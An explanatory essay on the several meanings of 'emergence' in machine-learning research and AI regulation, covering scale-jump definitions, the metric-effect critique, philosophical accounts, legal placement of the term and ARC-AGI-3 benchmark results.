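# What "emergence" means in machine learning research and in AI regulation

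## Five meanings of one word

In the sciences, emergence means that a whole system has properties that its parts lack, or that are hard to predict from them. Ant colonies and market prices are common examples. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) gave the word several meanings of their own, and people who draft standards and laws have since adopted it, often without specifying which meaning they intend.

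An "emergent" capability may be one that appears abruptly as models grow, one that seems abrupt only because of the test's scoring method, one that no engineer built in, one that belongs to a whole system but to none of its parts, or simply a new one. How a company interprets the word affects when it tests its models and what it tests them for.

### How developers train and score a language model

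A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the word that follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer on emergence that no programmer enters facts such as "apples grow on trees". Programmers specify the learning procedure and find out afterwards what the model can do.

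Loss is a continuous measure of error in this process, and lower is better. A model that gives the right word a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 on that word, and one that gives it a quarter has a loss of about 1.39. Scale means the amount of computation, parameters and data used in training. When researchers plot loss against scale for a series of models, the points fall close to a smooth curve. A curve fitted to these points is called a scaling law, and researchers can extend it to larger scales to forecast the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet.

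An evaluation is any planned test of what a model or system can do or tends to do. To learn whether a model can add or translate, a tester gives it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and applies a metric, the rule that turns answers into a score. The same answer can get very different scores under different metrics. If a model answers 578 when asked for 123 plus 456, two of the three digits are right. Under exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, it scores zero, while a digit-by-digit metric gives it two thirds. Scores on single tasks tend to change less evenly with scale than loss does, and much of the scientific dispute over emergence is about why.

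The legal texts refer repeatedly to developers and deployers. A developer (in EU law, a "provider") trains a model or places it on the market. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or services, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. The bank's chatbot is a system made up of a model, which is the trained network, together with a chat window, filters and access to customer records.

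### The older idea

George Henry Lewes first used "emergence" to name a philosophical position in 1875. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes the general notion as a combination of dependence and autonomy. A tornado depends at every moment on the dust and air that compose it, yet a person can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics.

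AI researchers mostly trace their use of "emergence" to *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but argued that no one could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. One of his examples compares molecules of increasing size. Ammonia is a pyramid with nitrogen at the top, and it turns inside out about thirty billion times a second as the nitrogen passes through the base. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms, made by a living organism, twists in one direction and does not flip. The same laws govern all of these molecules, but a chemist needs a different description for the large ones. Knowing the laws is not enough to produce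 that description. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity for thirty years before they explained it.

Jason Wei and colleagues drew on Anderson's essay for their 2022 definition of emergent abilities in language models. According to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, they took from it the idea that a change in quantity can bring a change in quality. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) objects that this misses Anderson's main point. It argues that "different" refers to a new and shorter description, such as the equations of fluid flow in place of the position of every molecule, and that a new description does not require an abrupt change. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) likewise concludes that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient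 for emergence in Anderson's sense. That seems right as a reading of the argument, although the essay gives some support for associating emergence with jumps, since Anderson wrote that a crystal displays its new symmetry "suddenly and unpredictably".

Philosophers also distinguish strong from weak emergence. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. It is weakly emergent when those truths are merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level. Strong emergence would mean that physics leaves something out, and Chalmers finds exactly one clear case of it, consciousness. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, thinks science can do without strong emergence. He observes that its defenders kept citing the same papers by the same two scientists,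 most of them about twenty-five years old, which suggests that research on it was not thriving.

Bedau's definition of weak emergence is more exact than Chalmers's. It applies to a system made of parts, with a rule that fixes how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions (including the starting state), but only by simulation, that is, by running the rule step by step. Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three survives, and every other live cell dies. These rules produce the glider, a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally by one square every four steps, though none of them refers to gliders. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino,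 throws off gliders and debris for a long time, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to let it run.

The two accounts of weak emergence differ on whether it depends on the observer. Chalmers treats it as partly psychological, so a property may be emergent to one person and obvious to another. Under Bedau's definition it does not depend on the observer, and even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps.

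Neural networks, which include language models, show the weak kind of emergence, as the legal scholar Daria Kim (2024) argues from their arithmetic in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* Each artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, applies a fixed function and passes the result to the next layer. A single neuron cannot predict what the trained network can, just as a single brick cannot provide shelter as a building does. The network's ability is new relative to the neuron, yet it follows entirely from the numbers and the rules, so the same inputs under the same conditions would give the same output. Kim concedes that deliberate randomness can make those conditions impossible to reproduce in practice. On this view, "black box" describes how little people understand of what the numbers mean and does not imply that the machine has any extra power.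 Kim therefore advises lawyers to stop looking for an agent that has emerged inside the software and to examine how the law should treat human causes that have become dispersed and distant.

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík appears to argue for a stronger kind of emergence in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), since he holds that a network's abilities do not reduce to the behaviour of its components. Much of his evidence concerns sensitivity to small changes. He cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021) in which changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth had as much effect as redrawing all the weights at random. But Bedau had already counted this kind of sensitivity, which is also studied in chaos theory, among the sources of weak emergence. It makes the outcome impractical to predict, but the outcome can still be derived.

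### The five readings

Wei and colleagues popularized the use of "emergence" to mean a *scale jump*, in which an ability is near chance in smaller models and appears abruptly, without having been predicted, in larger ones. Sceptics argue that the jump is a *metric effect*, meaning that the underlying ability improves smoothly and the scoring makes the improvement look abrupt. These two meanings are competing explanations of the same curves. The other three don't depend on which explanation is right, and any combination of them can be true.

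*Unprogrammed behaviour* covers anything a system does that nobody explicitly programmed or intended. Every ability of a neural network is emergent if the word means "not explicitly programmed", as CSET accepts, because people design only the structure and the training algorithm. Far fewer abilities qualify if it means "not intended", and which ones do depends on the designer's goals. Chalmers reached this narrower meaning by considering an operating system that became overloaded at around 35 users, a number that was not part of its design.

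A *system-level property* belongs to a whole because its parts interact, and none of the parts has it alone. The definition must mention interaction because nearly everything would qualify otherwise. Chalmers notes that even file cabinets and decks of cards have properties that none of their parts have. *Newly arising risk* is the everyday sense, close to "emerging", and means a risk that has recently appeared or that someone has recently noticed.

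| Reading | The comparison | Who is surprised | Evidence that would show the claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale jump | Smaller models with larger ones | Researchers who extrapolated from the smaller models | Steady gains in models of intermediate size, or a forecast from small models that came true |
| Metric effect | One metric with another, applied to the same models | People who saw only the first score | A jump that persists under well-chosen continuous metrics |
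| Unprogrammed behaviour | The design, or the designer's aims, with the behaviour | The designer | Code, training data or plans which show that somebody built or trained the system to do it |
| System-level property | The parts with the whole | Whoever tested the parts separately | One part that shows the same property on its own |
| Newly arising risk | Earlier with later | Whoever keeps watch on the risk | Records which show that the risk existed, and that people knew of it, before |

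The third row works only for the narrower version. If "emergent" just means that no programmer hand-coded the behaviour, almost nothing a language model does could count as evidence against the claim, and the word does not help a tester decide what to look for.

### One case under all five

Suppose a bank uses a language model for customer-service chat, and a security tester gets the model to write working exploit code, a program that uses a flaw in other software to break in. Suppose also that the model's developer kept good records.

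The developer had trained the model in several sizes. On a benchmark of known flaws, where an attempt counted only if it broke in, the smaller sizes scored almost nothing and the largest, which the bank uses, succeeded half the time. This looks like a scale jump. The developer then rescored the same attempts in stages, with credit for finding the flaw, for reaching it and for taking control, and the scores rose evenly from the smallest model to the largest. On that evidence, the jump was a metric effect. This may not reassure the bank, since an exploit that almost works still fails to break in. CSET notes that all-or-nothing metrics are often the ones that matter in practice.

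Whether the behaviour was unprogrammed depends on whose aims we consider. The developer had trained the model on security exercises and meant it to do well at them, while the bank wanted a model to answer questions about overdrafts. Writing exploit code is therefore emergent relative to the bank's aims, but it is a skill the developer planned.

The model also writes the exploit when run by itself, outside the bank's software. One part of the chatbot has the ability alone, so the ability is not a system-level property of the chatbot. It is one relative to the neurons, as Kim's bricks show, so anyone who uses the word this way has to specify which parts they mean. If the model alone produced only faulty drafts, and the bank had connected it to a tool that runs code and returns the error messages, the two together might produce a working exploit that neither could produce separately. The ability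 would then be a system-level property of the chatbot.

As for novelty, if other companies' models had been writing exploits for some time, security specialists would not see a newly arising risk, but the bank's own risk committee would, because it had never listed such a risk.

### Where the word stands in an official text

The word's effect in an official document depends on where it appears as well as what it means. Binding articles of a regulation, or the operative sections of a statute, create duties that regulators and courts can enforce. If a legislature uses "emergent" in one of these, someone will eventually have to decide which meaning applies. Judges follow a statutory definition if there is one; otherwise they usually begin with the ordinary meaning, which for this word may well be closest to newly arising risk.

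A section heading in a law imposes no duty. Courts may consult it when the provisions beneath it are unclear, but some legislatures have enacted rules that give headings no legal effect. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and give the reasons for it. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret the articles but not to override them. A lawyer could cite a recital about unforeseen capabilities to support a broad reading of a testing duty, but could not derive the duty from the recital alone.

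Voluntary guidance, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, binds nobody by itself. It gains weight when a customer writes it into a contract or a court uses it to judge what a careful company would have done. Technical standards, drafted by expert committees for bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, also start out voluntary, but a law can raise their standing. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard can rely on a presumption that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, once the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. A definition of "emergent" in such a standard could affect an engineer's daily work more than the same word in a recital. A bill has no legal force until it becomes law, no matter where in its text the word appears.

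## Emergence as a sudden gain in ability with scale

The most widely used technical definition of emergence in machine learning comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". Read literally, this includes an ability that improves a little with every increase in size, as long as the smallest models lack it. CSET compares such a case to a professional basketball player, who lacked certain skills at the age of five and gained them through years of small improvements.

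Wei and colleagues did not mean to include gradual gains, and they add two conditions in the text around their definition. First, the gain must be abrupt. Performance stays "near-random until a certain critical threshold of scale is reached" and then rises well above that level. Near-random means roughly the score from guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question and practically zero when the model has to write the answer to a sum. Second, the gain must be unpredictable, meaning that nobody could have foreseen the ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

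Neither condition is exact. The paper sets no minimum steepness for the rise. Berti and colleagues describe its addition to older definitions as "magnitude", but that differs from steepness, since a score can rise a long way slowly. Wei and colleagues also present unpredictability as a consequence of the ability's absence in small models, which follows only if "not present" means scoring at chance. If every small model scores 25%, the trend line is flat, and extending it predicts 25% for larger models too. If the small models score 26%, 28% and 31%, the ability may be too weak to use, but the line already slopes upward. Even a flat line rules out only forecasts made by extending that same score. Some other measurement of the small models might still have predicted the gain.

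### Where the wording came from

Wei and colleagues adapted their general idea of emergence from *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, a blog post by a Berkeley professor (Steinhardt, 2022). Steinhardt used "emergence" for "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale", and kept a separate term, "phase transitions", for the sharp ones. His examples included uranium, which sharply changes its behaviour when there is enough of it to start a chain reaction, and the specialisation of labour, which develops more continuously. Wei and colleagues instead treated "phase transition" as another name for emergence in language models, which made abruptness part of the concept.

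Steinhardt also counted more than model size as scale, including the price of storage. Warren Weaver suggested statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988, by which time researchers could afford to store millions of sentences. A week after the first post, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), Steinhardt described emergent behaviour as new capabilities "not explicitly designed or intended" that result simply from scaling. That description combines two properties, appearing suddenly with scale and not being programmed, but an ability can easily have only one of them.

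The emphasis on surprise comes more from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They observed that developers could forecast a model's loss accurately and still not know what the model would be able to do. They compared this to the weather, where daily conditions are harder to predict than seasonal averages. Loss is an average over everything the model might be asked to predict, and any one task contributes very little to it, so loss can fall smoothly while the score on one task jumps. This does not explain why a particular ability appears when it does, which the group wrote was unclear.

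Because loss falls predictably with scale, a company can justify spending heavily on a larger model. But it may discover the model's specific abilities, including harmful ones, only after release.

### The evidence of 2022

Wei and colleagues collected results that others had published. Their main figure covers eight tasks and five families of models: GPT-3 from OpenAI, LaMDA and PaLM from Google, and Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind. Each point on a curve is a separate model. The horizontal axis shows training compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training, and the vertical axis shows the score.

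The testers used few-shot prompting, which means they put a few solved examples of a task in the model's input before a new question, without adjusting the model's parameters. Four of the eight tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks contributed by many researchers. Another was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics. The table shows the scale at which Wei and colleagues found some of the jumps. Word in Context, in the last row, tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences.

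| Ability | Family | Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 5.0 × 10²³ | 70 billion |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
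| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

These figures show where performance first rises above chance, which is far short of competence. Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition was under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion, where the ability is said to emerge, and 80% at 175 billion. Whether a model has beaten chance is also a matter of judgement. Wei and colleagues count the smaller Gopher models as guessing on MMLU, while Ganguli and colleagues put them a little above the 25% expected from guessing.

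A task that the largest available model fails may still be possible for a larger model of the same general design. On the Word in Context benchmark, GPT-3 did no better than chance at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but used about eight times as much training compute, later scored above chance.

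The paper also counts a technique as emergent if it helps only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 10²³ training FLOPs. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved much larger ones. The threshold can be far lower for other techniques. Training a model to write out its working for eight-digit addition began to help at 40 million parameters, with less than a twenty-thousandth of the compute that Word in Context required.

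### What the curves leave open

The curves have few points. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether accuracy in addition rose steadily from 8% to 80% between those sizes or stayed low until just before the larger one. The logarithmic axis, on which each step multiplies the compute by ten, also makes the gain look more sudden. Between those two models, compute grew about thirteenfold and accuracy grew tenfold, so the gain was slightly less than proportional to the compute. The earlier rise from under 1% to 8% is more striking.

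Training also differed between model families. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to beat chance on the BIG-Bench arithmetic test. On 14 other BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and differences in design may explain this, but nobody had tested these factors separately because doing so would have cost too much. They therefore do not claim that any ability requires a particular scale. Within a family, developers often trained every size of model on the same amount of text, so the curves cannot separate the effect of more parameters from that of more computation.

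A more serious gap is that researchers usually train only one model of each size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) shows, on a family of open models called Pythia, that models of the same size may or may not acquire an ability depending on the random numbers they start training from. The point in training at which an ability appears is also random. Larger models acquire the necessary internal patterns faster on average, so scale makes an ability more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

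Suppose three in ten training runs produce some ability at one model size, and eight in ten do at a size ten times larger. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 56% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed. That would look like a threshold, although the probability of acquiring the ability only rose from 30% to 80%.

Finally, Wei and colleagues were looking for jumps. Berti and colleagues count 137 emergent abilities in their catalogue, which shows that such curves were common in the published results, but not that a typical ability develops this way. Many tasks improved smoothly, and on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still scored at about chance level.

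### How later authors state the definition

The models in these curves are now several generations old, but the definition is still in use. Berti and colleagues' 2025 survey quotes the formal sentence together with the passage on thresholds and extrapolation, as if all of it were the definition. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) does the same and calls it the most used definition in current academic work. It then adds Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 objection that much of the apparent sharpness comes from the choice of metric.

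Other recent papers keep only part of the definition. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes emergent capabilities as those "not smoothly predictable with scale", which surprise even a system's designers. This description doesn't require the capabilities to be absent in small models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* introduces the term as a sharp rise in ability past a certain size, without mentioning surprise. A policy analyst who reads in a 2026 paper that a capability is "emergent" therefore still has to check which of these conditions the researchers tested.

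Berti and colleagues favour a stricter standard, taken from Krakauer and colleagues. They consider an ability most convincingly emergent when researchers can find a compact mechanism inside the network that explains it and can change the behaviour by intervening on that mechanism. They say most of the 137 abilities have never been tested this way. Passing such a test would be better evidence of a real change inside the model than a benchmark curve, but the requirement differs from the one in the 2022 paper.

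### Cases that separate the conditions

Abrupt gains are often surprising, but they can sometimes be forecast. Suppose a developer uses a finer measurement of its small models to predict, correctly, that the next model will go from 3% to 60% on a benchmark. The benchmark curve still jumps, and extrapolating from the benchmark scores alone would not have predicted it, so a strict reader of Wei and colleagues could call the ability emergent. But the developer had warning, and much of the concern about emergence is that there will be no warning. It seems clearer to call this an abrupt gain and to reserve "scale jump" for cases that nobody forecast. CSET describes early attempts at such forecasts as having mixed results.

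An ability can also improve smoothly with scale and still change how the field works. With only a few examples in their prompts, GPT-3 set a new record on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and PaLM set records on three benchmarks of arithmetic reasoning. Before results like these, researchers had expected to need a specially trained system for each task. Because the scores had risen smoothly with scale, Wei and colleagues say that these abilities are not necessarily emergent, and they describe the change in the field as sociological.

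A model may also have had an ability all along. CSET's example is the instruction to "think step by step", which made existing models much better at mathematics without further training. Ganguli and colleagues recount that the makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. The models had not grown in either case. This is a problem for the definition, because "not present in smaller models" can only mean that testers did not find the ability with the prompts they tried. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* offers some direct evidence that this matters. Altering a small set of attention heads, the components that let a network relate one word to another, elicited abilities before the models would have shown them naturally.

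Some abilities appear as a model's loss falls, whatever its size. Wei and colleagues replotted the MMLU results against perplexity, a measure derived from loss, on a body of Wikipedia text. The curves looked much like those plotted against compute, because among the Gopher and Chinchilla models more compute went with lower perplexity. The pattern was different for parameters, since Chinchilla, which was trained on more text, scored above chance with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and similar compute. In 2024, Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size.

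A model's size also stays the same throughout a single training run, so the formal definition, which compares smaller models with larger ones, does not cover an ability that appears partway through. Loss on the training data does not always reflect such changes either. Steinhardt cites networks that answered their training problems perfectly after 1,000 steps but failed on new ones until about step 100,000, when they suddenly began to improve. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

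### ARC-AGI-3: a jump over eight months

The most dramatic recent jump is on a benchmark of simple video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes turn-based games on a coloured grid, with no instructions or stated goal. Members of the public could solve all of them. At the launch in March 2026, the best AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC Prize's results list, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

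This resembles a sudden gain in ability with scale, and it was also unexpected. ARC Prize had expected that even when AI models solved a game, they would still need many more actions than people. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that, in the adapted setup, the earlier GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called the model "a noticeable step-function change".

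But these scores are ordered by date, while the definition compares models by scale. The March and November models may differ in training data, design, the methods used after initial training and the amount of reasoning they do before each move. Some may have been trained on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. ARC Prize publishes the cost of running each test but not the compute used to train each model, so readers cannot plot the scores against training compute, as Wei and colleagues did.

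Much of the gain also came from changing the setup without changing the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the adapted setup, which preserves a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. On the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Some of the ability was already present in March. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had written to guide it, though the same software did not help on another game.

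The scoring also exaggerates differences. It squares a player's efficiency, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25% for the level. The test stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, and a model that hasn't finished by then earns nothing for the level. Even so, the results include intermediate scores, with 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, both in July.

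The closest comparison by size is between two Anthropic models that ARC Prize lists nine days apart in the autumn. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the company's small models, scored 2.82%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, from its middle range, scored 72.44%. That gap may well reflect scale, but to confirm this, Anthropic would have to train models of several sizes by the same method, preferably more than once each, and test them all on the same setup.

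## Emergence as an effect of how performance is scored

A benchmark score depends on what the model wrote and how the tester graded it, so a sudden rise could come from either. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the grading produces many of the published jumps. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match grading could make a series of small gains look like emergence, but they considered this explanation incomplete because jumps also appear on classification tasks, where the model only chooses a label.

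### The argument

The argument concerns tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes one at a time. In the arithmetic examples below, each digit counts as one token. The premises are roughly these:

Premise 1: As the models in a family grow, their loss per token falls smoothly.

Premise 2: The probability that a model writes the right token therefore rises smoothly.

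Premise 3: Testers often choose metrics that turn this steady rise into a steep or sudden one.

Premise 4: Their tests have too few questions to register the rare successes of small models.

Premise 5: Developers train few large models, so the curve has few points in the region where it climbs.

Conclusion: A score can jump although nothing in the models has jumped.

Premise 2 follows from the definition of loss. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a lower loss always means a higher probability.

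Premise 1 is more doubtful than it looks, because scaling laws describe average loss, whereas the argument depends on smooth improvement on the tokens of one particular task. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that these are different quantities. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore needed experiments as well as algebra to support the argument.

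### From single tokens to whole answers

Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, regardless of how it does on the others. Its expected score under exact match, which requires every token to be right, is then p to the power L.

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the model always writes an answer of the right length, the expected distance is about L × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For ten-token answers the two metrics give these results:

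| Probability that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

For ten-token answers, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three errors per answer on average and adds about 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors but adds about 80 points. This difference grows with the length of the answer and disappears for one-token answers, where the exact-match score equals p.

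In terms of loss, exact match equals e^(−L × loss), so halving the loss replaces the score with its square root. A model family that starts at 0.1% would rise to about 3%, 18%, 42% and 65% with successive halvings. If loss follows a power law, each halving requires multiplying scale by the same factor, so these points are evenly spaced on the usual logarithmic axis. The curve starts almost flat and then climbs steeply, but it has no break. It seems to have one only when the tester also uses few models or few questions.

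Multiple-choice tests distort the results in another way, because the usual metric gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and none otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that moves from 49% to 51% on the right one goes from zero to full marks. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the right option, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. This effect makes the score on a whole benchmark jump only if models start to get many of the questions right at about the same scale. Otherwise, the average rises gradually.

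The number of questions limits what a test can detect. If a model's true success rate is 0.1%, the chance that it gets every question wrong on a 100-question test is 0.999 to the power 100, or about 90%. Any success would give it a score of at least 1%, or ten times the true rate. The test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success. A model that gets half its tokens right has about this success rate on ten-token answers, so a tester could easily conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

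### Three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on arithmetic. They used the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in every prompt. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar jump as model size increased, but scoring the same outputs by token edit distance showed steady improvement. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. Exact-match scores also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

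Four models are not many for a claim about smoothness, especially when the largest is 26 times the size of the next largest. Berti and colleagues add that the edit-distance curves are visibly irregular and that the paper includes no statistical test of how well its formula fits the data. They also object that the plot with the extra questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from 10% to 100% look modest. This objection seems fair. The extra questions show that small models sometimes got the sums right, but the gain at the largest size was still very big.

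The second test was a meta-analysis of BIG-Bench. The researchers mostly used published scores because outsiders could not query the models. They calculated an "emergence score" by dividing the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the median step from one model size to the next. Four models that improved in equal steps would score 3. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed a possible jump anywhere. In a list of emergent cases that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, jumps occurred under only four metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Outputs were available for Google's LaMDA, so the researchers used the Brier score to rescore tasks that had shown a jump under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared.

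Berti and colleagues think the cut-off on the emergence score, which they give as 100, was too strict. They point out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. But the hand-labelled list, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, gives much the same result. A bigger problem is that the 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. If most of its results come from those metrics, most of its jumps would too, whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores one task under several metrics, and the other metrics seldom show a jump.

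"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also raises the problem of multiple comparisons. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and ten model families. The paper puts the number of combinations of task, metric and model family at about a million, although these figures multiply to 88,000. Even with 88,000 combinations, anyone who searches them all for jumps in performance should expect to find some by chance.

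For the third test, they tried to create jumps in computer vision, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they defined a metric that counted only the images with an error below a fixed cut-off, and the same networks appeared to acquire the ability suddenly. They got similar curves from networks that classified handwritten characters and digits, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but they cannot show that a metric created any particular jump in a language model.

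### What the argument establishes

If the argument is right, some reported jumps depend on the metric, and a tester who sees a jump under exact match cannot infer that anything changed abruptly inside the model. The argument does not show that large models lack these abilities. The largest GPT-3 added four-digit numbers far more reliably than the smaller ones under either metric. The argument also does not show that anyone can forecast when an ability will arrive, because the researchers rescored existing models.

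The paper says that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages" and allows that others may be genuinely abrupt. Schaeffer went further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". None of the paper's three tests supports that claim, because none predicted a model's score before the model was trained. Members of Congress also read the paper as a refutation of Wei and colleagues in a 2023 letter.

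### Errors that depend on one another

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that token errors are not independent. How much this matters depends on how the errors cluster. A model could get 90% of tokens right on ten-token answers by getting every token wrong in a tenth of the answers and every token right in the rest. Its exact-match score would then be 90%, whereas independent errors would give about 35%. If errors kept clustering this way as the model improved, exact match would rise no faster than per-token accuracy, and the metric would not create a jump.

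Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, later tested two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as addition and reversing a list. They report that the simple formula, p to the power L, does not fit the data well. In their alternative, small errors build up as a model works through a long input, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy therefore stays close to 100% on short tasks, then falls as the tasks get longer. Their formula has only two adjustable numbers and fits most of the tasks, though it failed completely on one. It also keeps the main idea of the mirage argument, that a gradual cause can produce a steep change in the score.

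In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Five of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant, independent accuracy of 99% per step, a model would not have fallen below 50% until step 69. Part of the reason was that models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier mistakes, which the researchers confirmed by planting errors in the record. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this weakness. For the others, extrapolating from first-turn accuracy would have greatly overestimated performance on later turns.

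*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that most errors occur at a small number of key tokens and that the rest are nearly always right. In that case, the exponent should be closer to the number of key tokens than to the answer's total length in tokens. A long answer with five key tokens would give a much gentler curve than the formula gives for its full length.

The result of the first experiment doesn't depend on token errors being independent. Schaeffer and colleagues measured it directly, by scoring the same GPT-3 outputs in two ways and getting two differently shaped curves. The independence assumption matters more to a forecaster who wants to calculate an exact-match score from per-token accuracy alone.

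### When only the whole answer counts

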